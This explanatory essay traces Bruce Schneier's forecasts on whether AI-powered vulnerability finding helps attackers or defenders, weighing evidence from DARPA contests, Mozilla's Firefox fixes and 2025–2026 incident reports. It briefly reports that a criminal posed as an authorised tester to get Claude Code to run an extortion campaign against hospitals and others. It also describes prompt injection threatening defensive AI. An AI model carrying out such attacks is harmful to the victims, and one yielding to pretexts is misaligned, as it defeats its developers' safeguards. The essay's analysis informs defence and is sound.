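# Bruce Schneier on AI, software vulnerabilities and whether attackers or defenders gain

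## Why did Schneier first expect AI to help defenders?

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer, author and lecturer at Harvard Kennedy School. Since at least 2018 he has written about what happens when artificial intelligence can find and exploit flaws in software. Attackers can use it to break into computers, and the people who write or run the software can use it to find and repair the flaws first. Schneier usually says that attackers will gain first and defenders will probably gain in the end. In his first essay on the question, from the spring of 2018, he expected AI to help defenders more and did not predict that attackers would gain first.

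Security specialists had reasons to listen to Schneier. He wrote *Applied Cryptography* (1994), which is one of the standard texts on its subject according to Pluralistic's *Bruce Schneier's A Hacker's Mind* (2023). He also created or co-created several important ciphers and started two security companies that larger firms later bought. According to a biographical note to Schneier (2022), his newsletter and blog had more than 250,000 readers.

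### The life of one flaw

Any large modern program contains hundreds or thousands of bugs, which are mistakes in its design or code. Most never matter. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its designers did not intend, and an *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack the system. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the people who could patch it do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

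Long before he wrote about AI, Schneier (2000), in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, divided the life of a flaw into five phases, which he called the window of exposure. At first the flaw is in the product and nobody knows about it. Then someone discovers it, and the danger depends on who that is. Next the flaw is announced, and more people learn of it. After that someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and the number of people able to attack rises sharply. Last, the vendor issues a patch, and the risk falls as users install it, though never quite to zero, because some users never install it. Schneier pictured risk over time as a curve and said that a security professional's job is to shrink the area under it. In practice, a quick vendor can skip the middle phases, and some flaws never get a patch.

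Attackers and defenders race at three points along that curve. First, each side tries to find the flaw before the other. Once the flaw is public, attackers write an exploit while defenders write a patch. After the patch comes out, attackers try to reach machines whose owners have not installed it yet. Defenders lose this last race surprisingly often. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card data through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, even though a patch had been available for a year and a half.

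A single flaw can be enough to let attackers into a network. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier (2021) gave the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau. In March 2017, Chinese military hackers got into the company's web portal for consumer complaints through a vulnerability in the software package Apache Struts. They then moved to other parts of the network, found usernames and passwords that gave them further access, and over four months downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

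### Why attack looked easier

In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, Schneier (2017) gave two main reasons for his often repeated view that attack is easier than defense on the internet. One is that modern networked systems are very complex, so flaws can exist in many places. The other is that the attacker picks the time and method, while the defender has to prepare for every kind of attack. The following year he gave an economic reason, which is that buyers reward software that is fast and cheap to make, so vendors ship software with bugs.

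Schneier's rule that attack has the advantage was a rule of thumb for the internet at large, and he accepted an exception for operations by governments. Rebecca Slayton had argued in the journal *International Security* that launching a cyberattack takes much more than finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and Schneier agreed that this other work makes the balance more even when governments are involved.

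In 2000, Schneier's remedy had been to have people monitor for attacks. He wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that because vulnerabilities were inevitable, good security had to include detecting attacks in progress and responding to them at any hour. He had a commercial interest in this view, having founded a company, Counterpane, to sell that service. But the business also exposed him to the weakness his later argument depends on, which is that a defense relying on people is limited by their speed and alertness.

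### The argument of 2018

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, an essay for the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Schneier (2018) began by dividing security work into what computers do well and what people do well. Computers have speed, scale and scope. They can launch an attack in milliseconds, infect millions of machines, and scan code or network traffic for patterns already described to them. People are good at work that requires thought, such as telling a real attack from a false alarm, understanding and adapting to an attack in progress, and finding new kinds of vulnerabilities. But they are slow, get bored by repetition and are bad with large amounts of data.

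The next step was that AI would let computers take over the human tasks and do them at computer speed. Schneier listed four capabilities that might follow:

- discovering new vulnerabilities, and above all new *types* of vulnerability, then automatically exploiting or patching them;
- reacting to what an adversary does, which includes reasoning about what a move means in its context;
- drawing general lessons from single incidents and applying them to other systems and networks;
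- spotting strategic and tactical trends in large datasets and changing tactics to suit.

Schneier acknowledged that attackers and defenders could both use everything on the list. But he wrote that defense was in the worse position at the time, "precisely because of the human components." Attacks already relied largely on the strengths of computers, while the response relied on tired analysts reading alerts. If AI removed the human limits on both sides, defenders should gain more because those limits had held them back more.

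Schneier hedged this heavily. He said that the list was incomplete, that many of his details were "likely to be wrong", and that AI would probably bring new, unforeseeable asymmetries. He cited Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. He also hoped only that AI would bring defense "up to par" with offense, though he called it the most promising technology he had seen for doing so.

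### Does the conclusion follow?

AI removes human limits on attackers as well as defenders. Whether defenders still gain more depends on how much of each side's work is human and whether AI can speed up that part.

As an invented example, suppose an attack takes ten hours, eight of machine time and two of human work, while the matching defense takes a hundred hours, ninety of them human. If AI does the human work ten times faster, the attack takes 8.2 hours and the defense takes 19. The defender then needs a little over twice as long as the attacker, down from ten times as long. Schneier's essay describes roughly this situation.

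In another case, the totals are the same but the work is divided differently. Nine of the attacker's ten hours are human, because finding a new kind of flaw takes a clever person. The defender spends ten hours on machine time, thirty on analysis, and sixty waiting for customers to install the patch, a wait that AI does not shorten. The same tenfold speedup cuts the attack to 1.9 hours but the defense only to 73, so the defender goes from taking ten times as long as the attacker to more than thirty times as long.

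Schneier offered no measurements to show which of these pictures is more accurate, and his own division of tasks slightly weakens his case. He listed finding new kinds of vulnerabilities among the things *people* do well, and many attacks start there. Slayton writes in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, that offense and defense require similar skills. If so, a machine that learns those skills can be used for both.

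Even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally, the balance between them may still shift. An article in War on the Rocks argued that more of an existing capability can in principle change that balance a great deal. This doesn't establish which side would gain, and other specialists disagreed with Schneier about that. Kroll, Michael and Thaw (2021), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity via Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to change security practice radically, but they also expected attackers to keep their asymmetric advantage and human operators to remain mainly in control. If people do stay in control, the human bottleneck that Schneier wanted to remove would still be there.

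*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, came closer to Schneier's view but made his prediction conditional. It argued that defenders can gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm them and if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. CSET called that outcome "far from guaranteed." The second condition is hard to meet for what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) terms "trailing-edge organizations", those with old software and too few security staff. In a later interview for Google Cloud, Schneier himself pointed to a delay that has little to do with anyone's thinking speed, remarking that a vendor will not like it when a customer modifies its product every other day on the advice of an AI.

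The 2018 essay gives a good reason to think that defense had more to gain from automation than offense did, but it mostly doesn't address whether defenders would actually benefit.

### The contest in Las Vegas

Schneier had one piece of evidence that machines could take over the whole job. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. In its summary of the *Cyber Grand Challenge* program, DARPA complained that finding and countering bugs was still "effectively artisanal." It wanted systems that could defend as fast as attackers could strike.

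More than 100 American teams registered to compete for a first prize of $2 million, according to Brumley (2018), whose company built the winning machine. DARPA cut the number of teams to seven. In the final, each machine got software that nobody had analyzed and ten hours to find the vulnerabilities in it, exploit them against the other machines and patch its own copy. The rules forbade human input once play began.

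The winner was Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, and DARPA (2016) announced that it would be the first machine to enter DEF CON's regular contest for human teams. Schneier's accounts of how it did there differ. In December 2017 he told a conference in Boston that the best computer had beaten the worst human team, in a talk covered in AIwire's *Fending off AI Armageddon* (2017). In the 2021 report he wrote that Mayhem came in last. His magazine column *Robot Hacking Games* (2022) gives the fullest account, saying that Mayhem came last overall but not in every category all of the time. The Boston account makes Mayhem look better than the later two do, and in the same talk he called the contest "your biggest harbinger."

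The contest was a real but limited sign of what was coming. It showed that one automated system could find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities without human help. It could not show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because every machine did both jobs. It also left out the slowest step, getting customers to install patches, because each machine patched itself immediately. Even so, repair was the hard part. Gizmodo quoted an observer who said that most teams found most of the bugs, and that a team which had trouble keeping its own services running "basically never recovered."

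None of the finalists in DARPA's 2016 contest used modern machine learning, as Schneier noted in his 2022 column. In 2021 he had guessed that machines would routinely beat human teams in less than a decade. A year later he wrote that he had no idea whether that forecast was on track, because DARPA had not repeated the event and China, which had held at least seven such contests since 2017, had published little about them. In October 2025 he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that current AI tools were "well beyond" the machines of 2016.

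### From one forecast to two stages

The simple version of Schneier's optimism lasted about nine months. In December 2018, his *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities* reached a similar conclusion with an argument that depends mainly on when someone finds a flaw, and little on human limits. Once software is on sale, an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it, while a defender can only try to patch it or block attacks. A developer who finds the flaw before release can fix it so that nobody can ever exploit it. In the terms of Schneier's 2000 newsletter, the window of exposure never opens. He said he would bet on a future in which machine-learning tools had eliminated software vulnerabilities, but that getting there would be "a dangerous ride" because attackers would first use the same tools on existing software.

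*The Coming AI Hackers* argues that the transition will be dangerous because old code stays vulnerable and in many cases nobody can patch it, but that over the long run a technology that finds software vulnerabilities "favors the defense." Schneier expected the same pattern for loopholes in tax and other law. He was more careful in the report than in his 2018 essay to limit this optimism to finding flaws in code. He wrote that we do not know enough to predict accurately whether defensive AIs will be able to detect and answer attacks on live networks at computer speed, which had been much of the subject of the 2018 essay.

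He did not always distinguish the two forecasts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Schneier Declares AI Hacking Will Favor Defense* reports that he gave the two-stage version at the RSA security conference in 2022, with attackers ahead on "the old stuff" and defenders ahead on the new. But in his column at the start of that year, he summed up the 2018 essay as a prediction that AI would help defense more "at least in the short term." The essay does not limit its prediction to the short term, which he had described in December 2018 and again in 2021 as the dangerous period.

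The 2021 report drew on a book that Schneier was writing and expected to publish in 2022. W. W. Norton published it on February 7, 2023, as *A Hacker's Mind*. *Prepare for AI Hackers*, the Harvard Magazine account of his views that accompanied the book, again describes software eventually becoming safer, with AIs searching programs for vulnerabilities before release. Its warning is mainly about financial, political and social systems, which people repair far more slowly than a software company ships a fix.

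## Why does he think attackers gain first?

For several years, Schneier based his forecast that attackers would gain first on reasoning about old code. In October 2025 he published *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* with Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, and Gadi Evron, a security entrepreneur. The essay opens by stating that AI agents "are now hacking computers." An agent here is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.

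The three argued that an AI can be useful without hacking better than a skilled person, as long as it excels in one of four dimensions: speed, scale, scope or sophistication. A clumsy program that tries the same attack on ten thousand networks overnight will probably get into some of them. They expected AI to excel in all four eventually. They also argued that AI reduces the skill, money and time an attack takes, and so "can turn rare expertise into commodity capabilities." That helps average criminals disproportionately, though they thought the most skilled hackers would probably keep an edge for now.

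Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch once a vulnerability becomes public, or on attackers being unable to use a flaw whose details stay secret. They noted that in September 2025 a research team had shown how to reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities quickly from public information. They also thought attackers might start looking for new vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months ahead. At the end they called all of this speculation and said AI attacks might not develop as they feared.

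### Checking the evidence from 2025

The essay's examples are real, but some are weaker than they sound. One is XBOW, a company whose AI tests systems by attacking them. In June 2025 it reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where outsiders report flaws to companies, often for money. The essay credits it with "over 1,000 new vulnerabilities." XBOW's own account, *The Road to Top 1*, reports nearly 1,060 submissions. Companies had fixed 130 of them and acknowledged another 303, most of which they had not gone on to fix. They marked 208 as duplicates, so about a fifth of the submissions were not new. They marked another 209 only as "informative", often because a company's rules excluded that kind of flaw. XBOW's staff also reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne required. Still, more than 400 acknowledged flaws in live systems is a lot for one automated tool.

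The second example is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The essay reports that the seven finalists found "54 new vulnerabilities in a target system" in four hours of computing. But the organizers had planted those flaws. They put 63 synthetic flaws into 54 million lines of real open-source software, and the teams' systems found 54 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The word "new" may come from DARPA, which published a conversation in which Tom Shortridge spoke of "novel synthetic vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that the contestants could not have seen before. Most readers would take "new" to mean previously unknown flaws in software that people use, and the teams found 18 of those.

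The contest is also odd evidence that attackers gain first, because the same systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. *SoK* (2026), a later paper reviewing the contest, found advances but a "persistent gap between technique capability and system reliability."

The criminal example is better supported. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one person who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort money from potentially 17 or more organizations in a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to connect from home, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools, and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. Ransom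 demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote that this criminal had automated "the entire cyberattack process." That is roughly right, although the person chose the aims, gave Claude a file of preferred methods and pretended to be an authorized security tester. The attacks Anthropic describes relied on stolen passwords and systems that were already vulnerable, and it does not mention Claude discovering a zero-day. The case is therefore good evidence that AI adds speed and scale, and that one person can now do the work of a criminal team, but weaker evidence that AI makes attacks more sophisticated.

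### Old code and slow owners

Schneier attributes attackers' early advantage only partly to AI. In a February 2026 interview, Rosenblatt's *How AI can boost defenders*, he repeated his older point about vulnerable legacy code and added that attackers move faster because they have "no bureaucracy or procurement." A criminal can download a new tool and use it the same evening, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and a legal review before it can try a defensive one. Schneier also said he had not yet seen good defensive AI tools. That seems too harsh, since DARPA had begun releasing its finalists' systems as free software six months earlier. But a system that repairs source code can't by itself protect a hospital that runs software it didn't write.

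Even when a patch exists, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that handling it badly can break a network's functions and do more harm than the flaw, so careful owners test it first. Their machines stay vulnerable in the meantime, and some machines never get a patch. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, contrasted phones, web browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update, with cars, electrical transformers, fridges and lampposts that are now online. They also worried about old banking and airline systems. Because owners won't patch all of these fast enough, Schneier and Raghavan wrote, "we may see a few years of constant hacks."

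The last cause is economic. Schneier told Google Cloud's interviewers that companies find it cheaper to be vulnerable than to be secure, because most of the cost of a breach falls on other people, often much later. If a company loses its customers' data, the customers deal with the fraud. The other causes can ease as old code goes out of use and purchasing departments learn to move faster, but better AI does not make a company pay for the harm it does to others. This matters for his forecast because the attackers' lead need not be temporary if this cause explains a large part of it.

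### Skill and ability

Schneier developed the "commodity" argument in a *Guardian* essay of June 2026, *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. For most of history, he wrote, people could do only what they had the skill to do. Computers separated ability from skill. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but such an attack did require a great deal of knowledge. Later, people mockingly called "script kiddies" ran attack tools that others had written and that they didn't understand. Each tool that became easy to get added possible attackers, and Schneier thinks AI is widening the gap between ability and skill much faster.

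He worries most about who gains the ability to attack from AI. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives. He argued that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their years of training also teach a moral code. People who get the ability from AI skip that training, and often belong to no profession whose norms could restrain them.

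An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog version of *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* objected that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, since a defense that stops one stops them all. That is mostly true for a single well-run network, but less true for a whole country, where many organizations have weak defenses and have so far escaped partly because nobody got around to attacking them.

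A better objection comes from evidence about what unskilled attackers get out of AI. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published a study of attackers' own prompts. Some attackers got "substandard results", tools that did little and were hard for them to update or improve. Sophisticated attackers built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems, or production lines for zero-days. Schneier had said that AI systems do better when skilled people use them, so the study doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that, at least in mid-2026, AI was adding to attackers' existing skill more than it was making up for a lack of it. Expert attackers were gaining too, perhaps more than anyone else.

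### Is it easier to exploit a flaw or to fix it?

Schneier made two statements in 2026 that seem to contradict each other. On April 13 he published *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, a blog post about a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. He wrote that finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than "finding plus exploiting", and that this gave defenders an advantage for the moment. In May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he wrote that "finding and exploiting is easier than finding and fixing."

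Much depends on how many steps "fixing" includes.

| Step | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Needs one that gives access | Needs to find as many as possible |
| Write an exploit | Has to | Can skip this, apart from proving that the flaw is real |
| Write a patch | Skips this | Has to, or waits for the vendor |
| Test | Can fail and try again | Has to make sure the patch breaks nothing else |
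| Install the patch | Skips this | Has to reach every affected machine, which is impossible for some devices |

The April statement is about the work an AI does, which covers the top of the table. Schneier's evidence was that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models. A defender could already benefit a lot from a cheap model that could find flaws, while an attacker still needed a model good enough to write the exploit. The May statement follows a remark that many systems can't be patched and that many of those that can be never are, so "fixing" there seems to include every step down to the bottom row. On that reading both statements can be true, because the defender's part of the AI's work may be easier while the defender has far more left to do afterwards.

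Schneier doesn't explain the difference, and he may have changed his mind. In April he warned that the defenders' advantage would shrink as stronger models reached the public. In May he cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was comparable to Anthropic's unreleased model. The first explanation fits the wording better, but a change of mind may well be part of the reason.

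The April claim is also weaker than it looks, because writing a patch can be hard for an AI too. In DARPA's contest, according to CyberScoop, the systems found 12 real flaws in Java programs and patched 11. They also found six in programs written in C, an older language common in operating systems, and patched none. The contest didn't test whether writing exploits would have been harder still, since teams had to prove that a flaw was real but didn't have to turn it into a finished attack.

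### What had happened by the end of 2026

By December 2026, investigators had seen attackers do most of what Schneier and his co-authors had described. Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026) covers the first known case of an attacker developing a zero-day exploit with AI, which Google disclosed in May. In October, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reported on criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organizations. People still approved what the AI did in those attacks. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes Microsoft's December investigation of a break-in at an internet provider. The attackers accessed subscriber records and planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes.

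A Google report from November bears most directly on the race to install patches. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, wrote that attackers had used an AI system that turned flaws into working attacks on its own. According to a summary by the IT firm Capstone Technologies Group, the system compares a program before and after a patch, identifies the flaw the patch removed, and builds an exploit for unpatched machines.

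If owners take thirty days to install a patch and attackers need twenty days to work out an exploit from it, machines are open to attack for ten days. If AI cuts the twenty days to one, they are open for twenty-nine. A vendor that uses AI to write the patch in 45 minutes closes the original flaw sooner, but only faster installation shortens the twenty-nine days.

More autonomy hasn't always made attacks faster. The security vendor Vectra AI compared five cases and found that the two in which nobody directed the individual steps were the slowest, at four days or more. One of those two took place under lab conditions. In a third case, which showed signs of AI help, a human attacker went from stolen login details to full administrator rights in under ten minutes. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but their times vary so much that a single fast time, such as Microsoft's 13 minutes,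 is weak evidence about attacks in general.

The security writer Daniel Miessler keeps a much larger list. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he reported that AI ran the attack in none of 27 published cases from 2024, and in 78 of 174 from 2026 up to mid-November. Schneier linked to this on November 25 in *Tracking Incidents of Hacking Using AI Tools* but drew no conclusion from it.

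The increase is striking, but "ran the attack" overstates AI's role in many of the cases. Miessler's site, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 289 cases since 2023. AI acted on its own in 25, was semi-autonomous in 67 and only assisted a person in 197. The yearly figures add up only if he counts the semi-autonomous cases as AI-run. He rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, about half. Some entries are frauds with cloned voices or faked video calls, which need no software vulnerability. Miessler also warns that the list covers only incidents that people noticed and wrote up. Even so, attackers very probably handed much more of the work to AI in 2026 than in 2024. The list can't show whether they gained on defenders, because it leaves out the attacks that defenders prevented.

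Tools are spreading faster than known attacks. Of the 154 free AI hacking tools that Miessler tracks, 14 have been used in real attacks and seven in confirmed breaches. Researchers found 7,596 new control consoles online for one such tool, ARTEX, after the code-sharing site GitHub removed it, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). A console shows that somebody installed the tool, perhaps only to try it. But the new consoles support Schneier's view that nobody can recall such tools after their release.

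Defenders are struggling to repair flaws as quickly as they are found. David Lindner, security chief of the company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) in April that the industry had "never had a problem finding vulnerabilities." Finding them is now even easier, and at the Black Hat security conference in August, Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US government, said that flaws awaiting repair were piling up "higher than they've ever been stacked before" (Miller, 2026, *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*). At the same conference, Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed years of underinvestment and expected a "really, really rocky road" before defenders benefit from the tools.

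Neither official put a number on the backlog. XBOW provides a small example from 2025, when about 45% of its findings were still awaiting resolution. Defenders found many of these flaws first, and an unrepaired flaw is dangerous only if attackers can find it too. But if Aisle could use older public models to find the same flaws as Anthropic, attackers can probably find a good share of the flaws awaiting repair.

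## Why does he expect defenders to gain in the end, and on what conditions?

Schneier expects defenders to gain in the long run mainly because they have to fix a flaw only once. After that, no attacker can use it against an updated machine, however good the attacker's AI becomes, and attackers have to find another flaw. In May 2026 he gave the example of the browser Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which "will never again be available to attackers."

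Schneier's blog post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), written when the news came out, called the number extraordinary. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) confirms the number and reports that Firefox 150 fixed all 271 flaws in April. They were zero-days in the sense that Mozilla hadn't known about them, but that doesn't mean each one gave attackers a way to break into a computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even a high-severity flaw usually isn't enough by itself, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process, and the attacker needs a second flaw to get out. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out which flaws would work in practice.

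"Never again" also holds only for people who update their software. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla had seen signs that an AI model, GLM 5.3, could use a Firefox patch to work out attacks on older versions.

### From checking code to networks that patch themselves

In their October 2025 essay, Adkins, Evron and Schneier described four overlapping phases through which AI might strengthen defense.

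In the first phase, AI makes vulnerability researchers more productive and lets more people do their work. The three compared this with reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. It was slow manual labor until tools such as IDA Pro made it possible for many more people. The second phase is VulnOps, their name for continuous, AI-assisted vulnerability research as a routine business operation. In the third, software companies make this research part of development, so that AI finds and repairs flaws before a product ships. Customers might also scan a product before buying it. The last phase is the "self-healing network", in which an organization's own AI agents find and patch flaws in the software it runs, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor.

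By the spring of 2026 Mozilla was doing something very like VulnOps. Its engineers began by watching an earlier Claude model look for ways out of the sandbox, then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file. The model had to write a test that triggered the suspected flaw, which eliminated most false alarms. The rest of the system removed duplicates and tracked each repair. In May Mozilla planned to scan every code change as it arrived, which belongs to the third phase.

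The fourth phase is much further off, and the obstacles are only partly technical. Vendors decide when patches come out, and most licenses don't let a customer rewrite the product. If a hospital's AI patches a vendor's program and the program then fails, somebody has to be liable. Schneier considers this a matter for policy. Where nobody can patch, he suggests using AI to inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the flawed program, though this is a weaker defense than patching.

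### What has to go right

Schneier set out his conditions in an April 2026 essay for the trade publication CSO, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. He said he was taking an optimistic view, and he named five unknowns that could prove it wrong.

The outcome depends partly on whether AI can find flaws in *closed-source* programs, whose source code is kept private. If AI needs the source code, defenders have the advantage, because the vendor can search for flaws and outsiders can't. Attackers can search commercial software too if AI needs only a copy of the shipped product, and Schneier expected that to be possible soon. In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported flaws found during testing of Mythos. But the testers may well have had the source code, and if so, the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could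 find with only the product.

Another condition is how well AI learns to write secure code. If it can reliably write code without vulnerabilities, defenders gain enormously, but otherwise attackers get a growing supply of flawed new programs. In April Schneier thought that AI-written programs generally had many vulnerabilities, partly because models learn from insecure code and partly because many people who ask AI for programs don't understand security. He saw one remedy, which is that an AI that finds flaws can help train an AI that writes code. The Firefox results don't show whether AI can write secure code, since they concern flaws in existing code, one of them 20 years old. In May he argued that AI had become much better at writing software in six months and would therefore write more secure software. That doesn't quite follow, because a program can do everything its user asked for and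 still have vulnerabilities. Mozilla also warns that AI may make programs too complex for people to understand, so that bugs get harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

Patching is the unknown with the most evidence, and the evidence is mixed. Defenders gain if AI can write reliable patches quickly and customers install them quickly. If either fails, attackers still have time to exploit the flaws. Schneier suggested that AI could test patches in a copy of the customer's system, which would shorten the wait before installation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 Firefox flaws and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) describes Firefox's move to a faster release cycle in September. But people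 still do a lot of the work, and more than 100 contributed code to the spring repairs. By November, security fixes took 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. According to the same article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the large number of AI-found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

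Unlike Mozilla, many projects don't have the resources to do this. Radare2, a free tool for analyzing programs, has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby and writes as pancake. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes an email he got at one in the morning in October with 372 vulnerability reports from Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects. He found no false positives. His project's policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours.

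Schneier also doubts whether defenders can trust their own AI. A defensive AI has to read material that attackers can tamper with, such as code and network traffic, and attackers can hide instructions in it, which is called *prompt injection*. He thinks it's unclear whether anyone will ever solve this. He calls it a "trusting trust" problem, after a lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that a doctored compiler could plant a back door in a program whose source code looked clean. If defenders can't prevent such manipulation, a self-healing network becomes a very attractive target, because it has permission to change software everywhere. Mozilla's success doesn't show that defenders can prevent it, because Mozilla's engineers still review the patches, a check that defenders would lose in the fourth phase.

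### Are flaws sparse or dense?

The remaining unknowns are how many flaws there are, how hard they are to find, and how much attackers coordinate. Schneier had considered the number of flaws in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014). If flaws are sparse, every patch helps, but if they are plentiful, attackers and defenders mostly find different ones, and patching hardly slows attackers. He thought they were plentiful, though some were much easier to find than others.

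The security specialist Dan Geer took up the question a few months later in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014). He pointed out that removing one flaw of six is a real improvement, while removing one of six thousand makes no detectable difference. Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any rival's bid, and publish them.

As an invented example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and an attacker finds 100 of them at random. If defenders independently find and patch 100, each of the attacker's flaws has a one-in-ten chance of being patched, so about 90 remain usable. If AI lets defenders patch 800, only about 20 remain usable. The outcome depends on the share of flaws that defenders can find and fix, so a good enough tool can make patching as effective when flaws are dense as when they are sparse.

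Twenty flaws are still plenty for an attacker who needs only one, but breaking into a target with several layers of protection may take a chain of them. If an attack needs three particular flaws, the chance that all three remain unpatched is about 73% in the first case (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and less than 1% in the second (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Schneier's argument is therefore much stronger for a browser like Firefox than for a cheap camera with one bad password check.

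Some real flaws are easier to find than others, which helps defenders because both sides tend to find the easy ones. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) tried to measure this overlap by counting how often two independent parties had reported the same flaw in a set of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

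Ablon, Herr and colleagues noted in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that a low rediscovery rate may mean either that software has so many flaws that patching one protects little, or that flaws are so hard to find that others are unlikely to find the same one. The data also come from people who reported flaws, so they leave out attackers who keep quiet, and they predate the current AI tools. If attackers and defenders search with similar models, they will probably find more of the same flaws, and each patch will then be more likely than in 2017 to fix a flaw that attackers have also found.

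Evidence from 2026 suggests that even well-maintained programs have many flaws. Pancake had already fixed everything that an earlier OpenAI tool found in radare2 before the 372 reports arrived, so a clean result from one model doesn't mean that a better model will find nothing. Firefox 159, released in October, contained 167 security fixes, according to News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026). That count isn't comparable with earlier ones because Mozilla had started to list flaws individually that it used to group together. Mozilla still maintains that "the defects are finite", and that it has seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. That is plausible for code that people designed to be understandable, but nobody knows how many flaws Firefox has left.

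### Who pays for the search?

As AI clears out the obvious flaws, the remaining ones will take more computing power to find, so it matters who can spread the cost of that computing. Attackers already spread it over many targets, since one exploit works against everyone who runs the same program. Schneier hopes defenders will share the flaws they find. When one defender's AI finds a flaw, that discovery could protect every user of the program, and he imagines a market in which the other users pay the finder. If defenders don't share, each has to repeat the search alone.

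*Instant software*, his name for programs that an AI writes on demand for one user or purpose, would change what attackers and defenders spend. If finding a flaw costs $10,000 and 1,000 companies run the same program, an attacker spends $10 per victim, and defenders who share the work spend $10 each. If every company has its own program, the attacker has to spend $10,000 on each and will leave most of them alone. The attacker also usually can't get a copy of the code to study. Schneier counts this diversity as an advantage for defenders, and it probably is, but it also makes sharing less useful, because the other companies learn little from a flaw in one company's program. The advantage also shrinks if people upload their programs to shared libraries, or if one AI model makes the same mistake in all thousand programs.

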